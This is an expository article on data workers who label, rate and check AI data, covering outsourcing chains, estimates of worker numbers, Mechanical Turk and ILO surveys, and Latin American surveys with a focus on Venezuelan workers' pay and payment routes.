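# Data workers in non-English-speaking countries and the study of AI production

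## Data work and how AI producers buy it

Data work is the human work of producing, labelling and checking the data and outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It includes marking pedestrians in photographs, transcribing recordings, rating a chatbot's answers, and moderating content, which means reviewing users' posts and deciding whether they may stay online. Some data workers are employed for a monthly wage, while others earn a few cents per task through a website. Both groups usually work outside the company that builds the AI system, often in another country.

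Research on data work began around 2010 and drew mainly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an American website for small paid tasks. In *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues consider this focus too narrow. They studied data workers in Venezuela, Brazil, Madagascar and France, and conclude that less-researched, non-English-speaking countries are important for understanding how companies produce AI "at planetary scale".

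AI producers buy data work in an international market with very unequal terms. Most data work needs only a computer and a connection, so a client can buy it from almost any country. The International Labour Organization (ILO) found workers in 75 countries on just five platforms in 2018. Demand comes from North America and Europe, and increasingly from China and India, while much of the labour comes from poorer countries. Casilli and colleagues trace one flow of work from the Philippines and India to Europe and the United States, another from Latin America to the United States, and a third from Madagascar, Côte d'Ivoire, Cameroon and Senegal to Europe, often through intermediaries in Morocco and Tunisia. Smaller flows link African countries to the Gulf and China. Their map is schematic, based on fieldwork and earlier studies, and does not measure trade.

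Casilli and colleagues studied workers in non-English-speaking countries, and they also looked at other platforms instead of Mechanical Turk, as well as companies with offices and staff. If annotators in Madagascar turn out to have employment contracts, which the older literature hardly mentions, the reason may be the country's language and colonial history, or it may be that Casilli and colleagues visited an office while earlier researchers studied a website.

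### What data workers do

Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *Where does AI come from?*, divide data work into three functions: preparation, verification and impersonation.

In preparation, workers make and label the data from which a model learns. For a voice assistant, some workers record spoken sentences. Others transcribe the recordings and note the speaker's tone, mood, age and gender. Adding such labels or judgements is called annotation, and it can require many workers. More than 50,000 people labelled the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, the collection used to demonstrate the power of deep learning in 2012.

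Verification means checking a system's outputs once it is in use, for example whether a search engine's results match what the user asked for. In impersonation, a person does part or all of a job that customers believe an algorithm is doing, as when workers in Madagascar watched the feeds of "smart" anti-shoplifting cameras in French shops. The motive may be deceit, but human operators can also be the first stage in building an automatic system, or step in when one breaks down.

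The scheme predates today's chatbots, but Casilli applied all of it to ChatGPT in an August 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South Are "the Secret Ingredient of AI Itself"*. Workers feed the model data and check that its results fit what users want. He said they also sometimes replace the machine, but gave no example of this.

Rating answers is still a main part of the work. A worker might see two replies to the same question and mark the better one, and the producer uses many such choices to adjust the model. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI employs human trainers for this purpose, much as Google has long used raters for its search results.

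In a newer kind of task, workers write down what makes an answer good. Code can be tested by running it, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write criteria for judging them. In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 follows Katya (a pseudonym), a writer who took such work from the American company Mercor. She joined several hundred people who wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. One task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Managers spoke only of "the client", so Katya never learned whose model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started.

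Test problems come from similar arrangements. For *ProfBench* (2025), a set of 80 tasks that require professional knowledge, a vendor recruited 38 people in eight countries, all with doctorates, business degrees or equivalent experience. They spent 10 to 20 hours on each task and wrote about 15 to 60 grading criteria for it. Reviewers sent back 41.4% of the criteria for improvement at some stage.

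AI agents, which carry out a job over many steps, have created longer checking tasks. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) read the full record of an agent's run, in which another model had flagged possible errors, and judged whether each flag was right. Each run took them about 20 minutes to check, or 30 if the agent had been writing code to analyse data. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also used hired annotation teams, all with at least undergraduate education, to read the long logs of coding agents. Robots need a different kind of data. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* ("Data workers behind AI join forces"), mentions Susana Opazo, a data worker in Chile who films her household chores so that developers can train robots on the footage.

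These jobs fit poorly with the usual description of data work as simple, short and repetitive. They also blur the three functions, since the people who worked on *Counsel* checked outputs, and their judgements then became a dataset. The range of pay has also widened. Casilli and colleagues cite an ILO average of $3.3 an hour for data workers on platforms, while bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 and more for specialists. Katya's cancelled project suggests that better-paid work is not necessarily more secure.

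### Outsourcing, offshoring and the range from platform to firm

AI producers, the companies that build or sell AI systems, employ their engineers but outsource most data work. This way they avoid managing a large workforce and setting its wages, but still dictate the standards the work must meet. Tubaro and colleagues argue that outsourcing itself keeps pay down. Whatever their skill, annotators outside the company cannot bargain for a share of its profits the way its engineers can.

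An employment contract helps data workers less than it seems to if their employer is a small contractor with little money and many competitors, because the contract gives them no claim on the AI producer. Lawmakers in richer countries have tried to help platform workers by reclassifying them as employees, but this approach has the same limit when the employer is such a contractor.

Offshoring, or sending work to another country, usually one with lower wages, is a separate decision from outsourcing. Tubaro and colleagues surveyed workers on a French platform that admits only residents of France and has mostly French clients, so the work is outsourced but hardly offshored. Tasks that require a local language or knowledge tend to stay where people have them. Much of the other work can move, and when it does, a few large buyers can choose among many suppliers, which pushes prices down.

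AI producers can buy data work in several ways, ranging from marketplace platforms to outsourcing firms. A marketplace platform is a website where clients post small paid tasks and registered individuals take them. Clients can find thousands of workers quickly and drop them just as quickly. Economic sociologists call such dealings arm's length ties, in which strangers are connected only by price and owe each other nothing once the task is done. An outsourcing firm employs or manages teams of data workers on contract. Its relations with clients are often embedded ties, which are lasting and involve training, trust and shared information. In Egypt and Madagascar, they can run for several years. One company may well use both, with arm's length ties for sudden peaks in demand and embedded ties for problems that need discussion.

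Much of the industry falls between open marketplaces and managed teams. Clickworker and Appen started as self-service marketplaces and now also recruit, train and supervise teams for particular projects. Mercor seems to fall in between too. It had Katya sign a contract and install monitoring software, and supervisors ran her project, but she had no more assurance of work the following week than a marketplace worker.

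A simplified example of labelling a street scene shows what difference the arrangement makes. A company developing a self-driving car has film from its test vehicles, and its software has to learn to recognise the objects in it. The company writes instructions for outlining every pedestrian, bicycle and traffic sign, including how to label someone pushing a bicycle.

On a marketplace platform, the company then cuts the film into single pictures and posts each with a price. Whoever takes the task draws the outlines, sends them back and waits for approval. Workers can lose their pay over a mistake, and they may have nobody to ask about unclear cases such as the bicycle. An outsourcing firm would take the whole batch under one contract, train a team, have a supervisor settle unclear cases with the client, and check a share of the pictures before delivery. Either way, the producer trains the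 model on the labels, tries it on new film, and can order more work where it fails. An AFP report in Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), credits such labellers with the ability of self-driving cars to recognise pedestrians. Casilli told Democracy Now! that people who train these systems may have to look at accidents, and that some suffer lasting psychological harm.

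An order can pass through several companies and countries. Tubaro and colleagues interviewed a worker in France who checked whether an American technology company's voice assistant had understood its users. A Chinese platform handled the order and advertised the job on a Japanese website, a Spanish subcontractor recruited the workers, and a contractor in Italy managed the work day to day. The researchers call such chains "deep labour", after the many layers of a deep neural network.

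They also find that the function of the work roughly matches how producers buy it. Preparation turns up everywhere but suits marketplaces, because variety and volume matter more than close control, and workers need to know little about the client's plans. Verification often exposes confidential material, and clients would rather keep impersonation quiet, so both suit firms or managed chains whose staff the client can trust. In Madagascar, however, they saw verification only in formal companies, as expected, but impersonation in both formal and informal ones. Their evidence comes from case studies with different kinds of data from each country, and they do not claim to have tested why producers choose one arrangement over another.

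### How many data workers there are

Nobody has a reliable global count of data workers. The most often quoted figures come from *How many online workers are there in the world?* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021) and the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023), but neither counts data workers specifically.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kässi and colleagues | 163 million | Profiles registered on 351 online labour platforms |
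| Kässi and colleagues | about 14 million | Profiles that have ever obtained work |
| Kässi and colleagues | 3.3 million | Profiles with at least 10 projects or $1,000 in earnings |
| World Bank | 154 million | Different people registered on platforms |
| World Bank | 435 million | People who did online gig work in the past year |

Kässi and colleagues found published membership figures for 162 of the 351 platforms, totaling 140 million profiles, and used web traffic to predict another 23 million on the rest. Their estimate of how many people had ever worked is much less certain, because it uses the average from seven platforms, on which the share ranged from 0.2% to 36.8%. Many people have accounts on more than one platform, and some share an account. After correcting for both, Kässi and colleagues estimate that about 9.3 million people had ever worked and 2.2 million had worked to a significant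 extent. The uncorrected figures are 14 million and 3.3 million, down from 19 million and 5 million in an earlier version of the paper.

The World Bank's lower figure comes from a similar method. For the higher figure, the Bank ran an online survey in 17 low- and middle-income countries that appeared when internet users mistyped an address or followed a dead link. Of the 7,015 people who completed it, 956 had done online gig work, and the Bank extrapolated from them to the world. It offered the survey in twelve languages besides English and thinks this is one reason the result is so high, which fits the suspicion that English-language research overlooks people. But the Bank also compared the result with an estimate based on Vietnam's labour force survey. The two were close for people who do gig work as their main activity, but the Bank's figure was more than four times higher when occasional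 workers were included.

None of these figures measures the number of data workers. All of them include freelance translators, designers and programmers, who may well be the majority, since small tasks brought in only $0.1 billion of the platforms' $2 billion in revenue in 2013, according to an estimate that the World Bank reproduces. Registration figures also include people who signed up and never did any work. Employees of outsourcing firms are missing. The preprint by Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021) treats business process outsourcing, the industry these firms belong to, as a separate matter, and the World Bank asked only about tasks for which a platform coordinates the payment. Because the figures include people who aren't data workers and omit some who are, it is impossible to tell whether they are too high or too low overall.

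Accounts of these figures tend to confuse profiles with people, and data work with freelancing. Casilli and colleagues write of 163 million people in data work and freelancing together, but their source counts profiles, and the World Bank derives about 89 million different people from the same figure. In 2026, the introduction to the Democracy Now! interview gave "over 160 million" as the number of people in data work alone. Casilli is more careful about the World Bank's range. He said in the interview that he was "a bit suspicious" of it, and had pointed out in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (2023) that it covers freelancing as well as small tasks.

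Newer sources are narrower or vaguer. *The economic impact of the data annotation industry* (Oxford Economics, 2025), commissioned by the annotation seller Scale AI, estimates the American market at $2.7 to $5.0 billion in 2024 and projects $10.3 to $19.0 billion by 2030. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, says only that there are "millions" of workers, mostly in the Global South. Workers are easier to count within one country or company. By one estimate, around 260,000 people in France were on data work platforms in 2019, and Mercor reports about 30,000 professionals working each week.

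AI producers could help researchers by publishing whom they buy data work from. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they had used, according to SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies. To build a public map of the links between technology companies, intermediaries and data workers, the student Cunyan Ma had to combine existing databases with news reports and her own research. She told Brown University for *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) that most of what anyone knows about data workers comes from anecdotal reports.

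## Amazon Mechanical Turk and the focus on English-speaking workers

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in November 2005 and permanently closed it on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Casilli and colleagues criticize the early literature for relying on this one platform and note that previous studies almost always dealt with English-language settings.

Amazon Mechanical Turk is named after an 18th-century chess-playing "automaton" with a chess master hidden inside. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), Amazon first built the service to label data for its own store. Clients, called requesters, paid from about a cent to a few dollars per task. They had 30 days to approve or reject an answer, and Amazon took no part in that decision, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's worker *FAQs*.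 Requesters could also post questionnaires, which brought academics to the service.

### Surveys of Mechanical Turk workers

University researchers used Mechanical Turk before they studied its workers. By 2010 they were paying people to test software, label images, judge search results and take part in repeats of classic economics experiments. They needed to know who these workers were to interpret their answers.

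In *Who are the Crowdworkers?* (2010), Ross, Irani and colleagues combined four surveys they ran in 2009 with two that Panagiotis Ipeirotis of New York University ran in 2008. The samples ranged from 300 to 1,010 people. Ross and colleagues posted their questionnaire on Mechanical Turk as an ordinary task, paid 10 cents for about two minutes of work, and let anyone take it, including people whose earlier work had often been rejected by requesters.

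The share of surveyed Mechanical Turk workers living in India rose from 5% in November 2008 to 36% a year later. Over the same year, the average age fell from 32.9 to 31.6, and the share of women fell from about 60% in the earlier surveys to 52%. Ross and colleagues attribute these changes to the new Indian workers, who differed from the Americans.

| November 2009 | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
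| Average age | 35.4 | 26.4 |
| Women | 63% | 34% |
| Bachelor's degree | 38% | 45% |
| Graduate degree | 17% | 21% |
| Average pay per hour | $2.30 | $1.58 |

About 27% of the Indian respondents said they sometimes or always needed the money to make ends meet, compared with 14% of the Americans. The Indians' average pay was about three quarters of the Indian minimum wage. Earlier surveys had described the workers as stay-at-home mothers, office workers on a coffee break and students earning a few dollars, a description that did not fit young Indian men with degrees. Later authors cite the study for its account of the early Mechanical Turk workforce, but it argued that the familiar picture of that workforce was already out of date. *Demographics of Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2010) later found that about 50% of workers were in the United States and 40% in India.

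The Indian share later fell. For *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (2018), Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis posted a survey every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017. It took about 30 seconds, paid five cents, and was open to each worker once every 30 days. They collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 people, of whom 75% lived in the United States, 16% in India, 1.1% in Canada and 0.7% in Great Britain.

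Posting the survey around the clock mattered because Americans made up about 45% of respondents at 10:00 UTC but about 90% at midnight UTC, which is evening in the United States. A researcher there who posted a survey only in the evening would have reached few workers from other countries.

Women made up 51% of respondents overall and 55% of those in the United States, but men were the majority in most other countries. Sixty percent of the workers were born after 1980, compared with 40% of working-age American adults. The American workers had a median household income of about $47,000, roughly $10,000 below the national median.

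Difallah and colleagues used the same data to estimate how many people worked on the platform, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If *n₁* people answer in one month, *n₂* answer in a later month, and *m* answer both times, the population is roughly *n₁ × n₂ / m*. In April 2015, 2,812 workers answered. In June, 2,828 did, including 593 who had also answered in April. This gives an estimate of about 13,400 people.

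However, the formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer, when in fact some workers took the survey month after month and many took it only once. Frequent participants were more likely to appear in both samples, which made *m* too large and the estimate too small. If *a* is a worker's propensity to take part, the expected overlap is *(n₁ × n₂ / N) × (1 + Var(a)/E(a)²)*, where *N* is the true population, so the error grows as propensities vary more between workers. Difallah and colleagues therefore estimated the spread of propensities from how often each person had appeared over the 28 months. Their model implies that 78% of all workers never appeared. Dividing 39,461 by the remaining 22% gives about 179,000 people over the whole period, of whom some 2,450 were available at any one moment. A more cautious method gives a minimum of about 98,000 people, while Amazon advertised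 more than 500,000.

This work on propensity also changes the figures by country. Indian workers' odds of taking the survey were about 1.46 times those of other workers, so their real share was probably between 10% and 14%. Casilli and colleagues quote the uncorrected 16%. Ross and colleagues had found the opposite tendency, with workers who mainly answered surveys more likely to be American. They thought text-heavy questionnaires might be harder for non-native speakers. The later survey may have attracted more Indians because it paid five cents for half a minute, which was good money by the platform's standards.

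Some workers may also have been outside the country listed on their account. A contributor to the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project that publishes data workers' own research, reports that most workers they talk to know of social media groups for buying and selling American accounts, though none admitted to having bought one. Difallah and colleagues checked locations with geolocation tools, which can miss people who hide where they are. The true American share could therefore be somewhat lower than 75%, though nobody knows by how much.

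Both surveys describe workers who mostly had other income, which is accurate on average but leaves out those who lived on the work. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls joining Mechanical Turk in 2015 after a serious illness, when few other jobs could be done from home, and relying on it full-time. In 2009, 18% of workers already spent more than 15 hours a week on the site.

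### Why research concentrated on one platform

Researchers probably focused on Mechanical Turk mainly because it was convenient. They could open a requester account, post a questionnaire and have several hundred answers within a week, without travelling or asking any company for permission. No other platform or firm offered anything as easy. Early results made later studies even easier, because researchers could compare each new survey with previous ones. When the International Labour Organization (ILO) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers in 2015, it based its country quotas on the figures that Ipeirotis was publishing.

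Researchers chose Mechanical Turk because it was convenient. Its workers were mostly American or Indian, partly because of Amazon's policies. In the early years, Amazon paid cash only to workers with an American bank account and gave the rest Amazon gift cards. It made an exception for India by introducing payment in rupees, a change that Oneindia's *Amazon Mechanical Turk announces Rupee payment option* (2007) dates to May 4, 2007.

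The timing of the rise in Indian workers doesn't fit well with a common explanation, the introduction of payment in rupees. Eighteen months after payment in rupees was announced, Indians were still only 5% of respondents, and their share rose to 36% over the following year. News of the option may have spread slowly, or something else may have attracted them.

In most other countries, Amazon still generally paid workers in gift cards. Shortly before the closure, according to Amazon's help page, workers outside the United States could receive a gift card, and "eligible" ones could transfer earnings to an American bank account. By then Amazon paid everyone in dollars. Turkopticon, a group of Mechanical Turk workers that campaigns for better conditions, listed 24 countries whose residents could open such an account through the payment company Wise. The list consisted of Canada, Australia and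 22 countries in Europe.

For *The Impact of Gift Card Payments on MTurk Workers*, Chávez (2024) interviewed seven workers from Pakistan, Colombia, the Philippines, Venezuela, Brazil, India and Kenya who were being paid in gift cards or had been in the past. Chávez lives in Venezuela and had himself received only gift cards in nearly ten years on the platform. Gift cards do not cover rent or food, so workers looked for ways to turn them into money, which Chávez describes as almost a second job, and lost a significant percentage in the process. Seven interviews cannot show how common the problem was, but they do show that people in these countries were working on the platform under conditions that would have deterred many others.

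Amazon also controlled who could join. Difallah and colleagues report that it restricted the enrolment of international workers in 2012. They believe it reversed this policy around May 2016, when the American share fell sharply and more Canadians, Britons and others appeared. The international share soon drifted back towards its earlier level. The 75% and 16% figures that later studies repeat therefore partly reflect Amazon's decisions about sign-ups and payment, and are weak evidence of who in the world was willing to do such work.

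Language narrowed the group further. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, noted that Mechanical Turk was available only in English and that requesters commonly limited tasks to residents of the United States. Ross and colleagues suspected that such limits on the best-paid tasks explained part of the gap between Indian and American pay. English gave India an advantage over most poorer countries. In a later report, the ILO linked India's large share of online work to its many educated English speakers, according to the Oxford Internet Institute, though most of the growth the ILO was explaining came from software jobs.

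Wu, Muldoon and Xia argue in *Global data empires* (2025) that studies of annotation concentrate on certain regions because of where AI companies have contracts, where researchers live and which languages researchers speak. They support this with examples rather than a count of studies. For instance, research from France covers France and French-speaking Africa, while other work connects the United States with English-speaking Africa.

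This explanation also applies to the newer studies. Casilli and colleagues, with funding mainly from France and partly from Brazil, did research in France, a former French colony, Brazil and one of Brazil's neighbours. They have widened the field considerably, but they too studied countries where they could speak to people.

Other proposed causes, such as confidentiality, have less evidence behind them. Amazon told workers not to share the content of a task with anyone except the requester, or with Amazon itself to report abuse. Workers could still answer questions about their age and income, and thousands did. But the rule may have made it harder to learn what they were labelling and for whom, which would fit a literature that covers who the workers were in far more detail than the AI systems they worked on. Companies with offices and staff can keep researchers out altogether. This gives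 researchers another reason to prefer an open marketplace, but it is hard to measure how many studies never happened because a company refused access.

Wu and colleagues give a more specific reason for the lack of research on China. Annotation there began to grow rapidly in 2019, just before the government's pandemic restrictions made fieldwork very difficult. Their team still visited eleven sites between 2019 and early 2024. The pandemic can explain missing studies from those years, but not why researchers had concentrated on Mechanical Turk for the previous decade.

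English-language authors may also overlook studies published in Portuguese, Spanish or Chinese. This is plausible, since people rarely cite what they cannot read, but someone would have to compare citations to establish it. If it is true, some of the "less-researched" countries have been studied in work that English-speaking readers have not noticed.

### Whether the focus matched the market

A defender of the early studies could say that they looked where the work was being done and gave a reasonable description of an important platform at the time. Mechanical Turk was the pioneer, and in 2010 about nine in ten of its workers lived in the United States or India. Researchers could not have surveyed large numbers of Venezuelan annotators before many Venezuelans had started doing this work. Ross and colleagues also kept repeating their survey and reported the change in the workforce as soon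 as they saw it.

By the mid-2010s, treating Mechanical Turk as representative of the market was harder to defend, because it left out CrowdFlower, a competitor of similar size with a very different workforce. By one estimate from that period, the two platforms together took about 80% of the revenue from small online tasks, in roughly equal shares, but researchers knew only Mechanical Turk's workforce well. When the ILO surveyed CrowdFlower workers in 2015, the largest group among the 353 respondents came from Venezuela (39 people), followed by Bosnia and Herzegovina (33) and Serbia (32). Only ten lived in the United States. The sample was not random, but it differed so much from the Mechanical Turk figures that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

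Mechanical Turk was also an imperfect guide to AI production. When the ILO surveyed workers on five platforms about the tasks they did, 65% mentioned surveys and experiments, the most common answer, and 8% mentioned tasks associated with training AI. The real figure for AI training is likely to be higher, because a third of workers did transcription or data collection, which can end up in a training set without the worker knowing. Still, much of what researchers learned on these platforms was about people paid to take part in surveys and experiments.

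Casilli and colleagues report that producers then began to need larger datasets and better annotations, the number of platforms tripled, and Mechanical Turk lost ground to its competitors. Wu and colleagues add that AI data work is now more likely to be done in outsourcing firms than on platforms, although the literature on platforms remains much larger. When Amazon announced the closure, Krista Pawloski, an organiser with Turkopticon, said that the site had been declining for years and that many workers had already moved elsewhere. A 2023 Swiss study cited by The Next Web found that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI models to do their tasks.

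So the early researchers' choice of platform is defensible, but it is harder to defend later authors' continued use of it, or of its old statistics, to describe data workers in general.

### The International Labour Organization's survey of five platforms

Berg, Furrer and colleagues (2018) made the first broad attempt to correct this picture in *Digital labour platforms and the future of work*, the ILO report that counted workers in 75 countries. They surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower in 2015, then ran a second survey in 2017 that added Clickworker, Microworkers and Prolific. Like Ross and colleagues, they posted the questionnaire as a paid task. They repeated it on different days and at different hours to reach people in several time zones, and also conducted 21 interviews over Skype.

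The 2015 survey produced 1,167 usable responses. In 2017, Berg and colleagues kept responses from 2,350 of the 3,345 people who took part, removing those who had stopped partway, answered more than once, or failed attention checks. They removed 11% of respondents on Prolific and 46% on Microworkers. If some people failed the attention checks because they misunderstood a question, the checks would have removed weaker readers as well as careless ones.

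| Platform | Respondents kept, 2017 | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 489 | India, 251 |
| CrowdFlower | 355 | Venezuela, 65 |
| Clickworker | 455 | Germany, 177 |
| Microworkers | 556 | United States, 166 |
| Prolific | 495 | United Kingdom, 232 |

Each platform's largest group of respondents came from a different country. Berg and colleagues deliberately shaped the mix on Mechanical Turk, where they admitted almost only Americans and Indians and wanted to hear from more Indians than in 2015. They set no such quotas on the other four platforms. A researcher who had studied only Clickworker would have described data work as largely German, so generalising about the world's data workers from any one of these platforms is a serious problem.

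The wider sample also changed the description of the workers. One in three was a woman, falling to one in five in developing countries, whereas women had been a slight majority on Mechanical Turk. About 57% had at least a bachelor's degree. Crowdwork, the report's term for such online tasks, was the main source of income for about a third of the workers, and almost nine in ten had had work rejected or payment refused. These workers were more like the young, educated Indian men whom Ross and colleagues had noticed in 2009 than the American mothers and students in the earliest surveys.

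The survey by Berg and colleagues reached many countries where English is not the main language, but only through five platforms that they describe as English-speaking. Each round included one person in China. The 2017 round included 58 people from Africa, 22 of them in Nigeria, and none from Madagascar, Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire or Cameroon, the countries from which Casilli and colleagues trace data work to Europe. Employees of outsourcing firms were outside the survey's scope. Searchlight's *ILO unveils new data on web-based platform work in Latin America* (2025) describes a later ILO survey of more than 1,000 web-based workers in 21 countries in that region.

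The best-known results concern pay. Across the five platforms, workers earned an average of $4.43 per hour of paid work in 2017. For each of those hours, they spent another 20 minutes on unpaid work such as looking for tasks and taking qualification tests. With this time included, the average fell to $3.31 an hour and the median to $2.16. Counting both paid and unpaid time, workers averaged $4.70 an hour in North America, $3.00 in Europe and Central Asia, $2.22 in Asia and the Pacific, and $1.33 in Africa.

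The gap between $4.70 and $1.33 is large, but the African figure comes from at most 58 people. The comparison also mixes the effects of region and platform, because 45 of the 58 were on Microworkers, while more than half of the North Americans were on Mechanical Turk or Prolific. The sample includes too few Africans to show whether an African and an American on the same website would differ less than these averages suggest.

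Berg and colleagues compared Indians and Americans on Mechanical Turk more carefully, using regression to account for age, gender, education and experience. In 2017 the Americans earned about 4.7 times as much per hour in dollars, or about 1.4 times as much after adjusting for what a dollar buys in each country. In 2015 they earned about 3.4 times as much in dollars, but practically the same in purchasing power. Indian labour was therefore far cheaper for clients paying in dollars, even in 2015, when workers in both countries could buy about as much with an hour's pay.

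## Venezuela, Argentina and Brazil: one questionnaire in three economies

The ILO's survey of five platforms reached relatively few Latin Americans. For *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) gave the same long questionnaire, in Spanish or Portuguese, to data workers in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela. Most of the Venezuelans lived on their earnings from data work, while more than half of the Argentines saved theirs. Almost two thirds of the Brazilians were women.

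### The survey

The questionnaire had more than 100 questions about education, family, jobs, income, internet use and data work. The researchers posted it as a paid task on Microworkers, an American marketplace platform whose tasks range from training AI to clicking "like" on social media. They ran the Spanish version in December 2020 and January 2021, then paid some respondents for follow-up interviews. Because the pandemic might have distorted the answers, they contacted the same people again in spring 2022 and posted the original questionnaire on a second platform, Clickworker. They interviewed more Argentines in autumn 2023, for a total of 15 interviews in Argentina and 22 in Venezuela. In Brazil they interviewed 15 people from social media groups, then posted a Portuguese version of the questionnaire on Microworkers in January 2023.

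| | Venezuela | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 214 | 220 | 477 |
| Women | 36% | 30% | 64% |
| University degree | 63% | 41% | 43% |
| Data work is the main source of income | 75% | 31% | 34% |
| More than 20 tasks a month | 51% | 19% | 11% |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $70 | $83 | $112 |
| Use of earnings: necessities | 68% | 20% | 34% |
| Use of earnings: savings | 24% | 55% | 34% |
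| Had not earned enough to use | 5% | 15% | 28% |

Other papers from the same project give different totals. Casilli and colleagues report 283 questionnaires and 19 interviews for Venezuela, from the same two platforms. Tubaro and colleagues' *Where does AI come from?* gives only a combined total of 2,428 questionnaires and 58 interviews for Spain and Latin America. The samples overlap, so adding the totals would count some participants twice. The profile of the Venezuelans is nearly the same in each paper.

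Like the earlier platform surveys, this one has no representative sample and probably overrepresents people who take many tasks. But the researchers used nearly the same method in all three countries, so the method is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between Argentina, where 30% of respondents were women, and Brazil, where 64% were.

The smaller gaps between countries mean little. Argentina and Brazil have almost the same share of graduates in the table, and *Fabricar os dados* ("Manufacturing data"; Viana Braz, Tubaro and Casilli, 2024) puts the Brazilian share at 49.5% rather than 43%, with the same number of respondents. Average earnings are also a poor guide to what a typical person made, because a few people earned far more than the rest and about a third of the Argentines earned almost nothing.

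The timing of the surveys also matters, because most of the Spanish speakers answered during the pandemic and the Brazilians about two years later. When Tubaro and colleagues went back to their Spanish-speaking respondents in 2022, they found that turnover had been high overall, but lower in Venezuela and especially in Argentina. They infer that restrictions on movement had pushed people towards platforms in 2021, and that bad economic conditions then kept Venezuelans and Argentines on them.

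### Venezuela: living on dollar payments

Venezuela depended on oil exports and lost much of its income when prices fell in 2014. Political instability, corruption and international sanctions deepened the crisis. According to a Venezuelan university study cited in Posada's *Deeply Embedded Wages* (2024), the economy shrank by 80% between 2013 and 2021, and the minimum wage was under $20 a month. Estimates of inflation in 2021 range from 600% (Tubaro and colleagues) to 2,348% (Posada).

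Posada interviewed 38 Venezuelan data workers in 2021 and went back to four of them in November 2022. One, Katherine, gave an example in which a payment in bolivars, the national currency, lost about 7% of its dollar value between nine in the morning and one in the afternoon. Another, Enrique, said that his wife earned seven million bolivars a month, then worth about $2.30. He estimated that his household of four needed about $50 a week for food alone.

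In these conditions, even a very small payment in dollars is attractive because the money keeps its value. The survey respondents earned an average of $70 a month from data work, which was more than three times the minimum wage but only about half the average Venezuelan wage of $138 that Tubaro and colleagues cite from a slightly later source.

These workers were often highly qualified, and many of the 63% with degrees had studied engineering or computing. Posada interviewed Olivia, a petroleum engineer who had analysed oil samples for the state oil company. She had tried data work as a student in 2016 and made it her main job after the company laid her off during the pandemic. Tubaro and colleagues call this a "virtual brain drain" because such people stay in the country but spend their working hours on simple tasks for foreign clients.

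Poverty and earlier public investment both help explain why so many Venezuelans joined these platforms. During the oil boom of the 2000s, the government expanded education, distributed locally made computers and subsidised electricity and internet access. Many of Posada's interviewees still used those computers. The crisis therefore hit a population that was already equipped for remote work. Tubaro and colleagues report that Schmidt, who studied data work for self-driving cars, found that nearly 75% of the workers on some platforms were Venezuelan.

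The same infrastructure was now failing. Power cuts, slow connections and ageing computers shut workers out of tasks that need a fast machine and made errors more likely. Many got up very early to be online during their clients' business hours. They used translation software, programmed keyboard shortcuts and wrote bits of code to finish tasks before other people took them.

### Captchas and selfies

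Venezuelans have a reputation on the platforms for accepting the lowest-paid tasks, such as solving captchas. A captcha is a puzzle, such as a distorted word or a grid of pictures, that a website uses to keep out automated programs. Someone who wants to get a program past it can pay a person to solve it. The answers can also serve as labels for training image recognition. Workers told Tubaro and colleagues that specialised platforms, usually in Russia, paid between $0.50 and $1.50 per thousand captchas.

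If the price per thousand captchas is *p* dollars and each captcha takes *t* seconds, including the wait for the next one, the hourly pay is *3.6 × p / t* dollars.

| Assumed time per captcha | Hourly pay at $0.50 per thousand | Hourly pay at $1.50 per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $0.36 | $1.08 |
| 10 seconds | $0.18 | $0.54 |
| 20 seconds | $0.09 | $0.27 |

Someone who solved a captcha every ten seconds for 160 hours a month would complete 57,600 and earn between $29 and $86. This assumes constant work and no wrong answers, so real earnings would be lower. But even $29 was above the Venezuelan minimum wage in 2021, which helps explain why an engineer might accept such a task.

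Better-paid tasks could involve other risks. Some clients paid $3 to $5 for a set of selfies to train face recognition, as much as workers earned for solving several thousand captchas. Workers told the researchers they worried about what else might happen to the pictures. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) describes similar tasks on a platform that asked Venezuelans for photographs of family members, including children, along with their age and gender. Workers liked these tasks because they paid best, and their need for money outweighed their concerns about privacy.

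### Getting paid

An American data worker can transfer earnings to a bank account, but in Venezuela the money usually goes through several companies and people before anyone can buy food with it. Posada traced these steps for workers on three platforms. Two paid through PayPal and one through AirTM, a Mexican payment company.

In June 2021, PayPal charged Venezuelans 0.89% to transfer money out of their accounts, but the rate rose with the amount and exceeded 5% on $100. AirTM paid workers in AirUSD, a currency that exists only within its system, and took a 1.25% commission. To convert AirUSD, a worker had to find another user willing to send money to a bank account or digital wallet in exchange for it.

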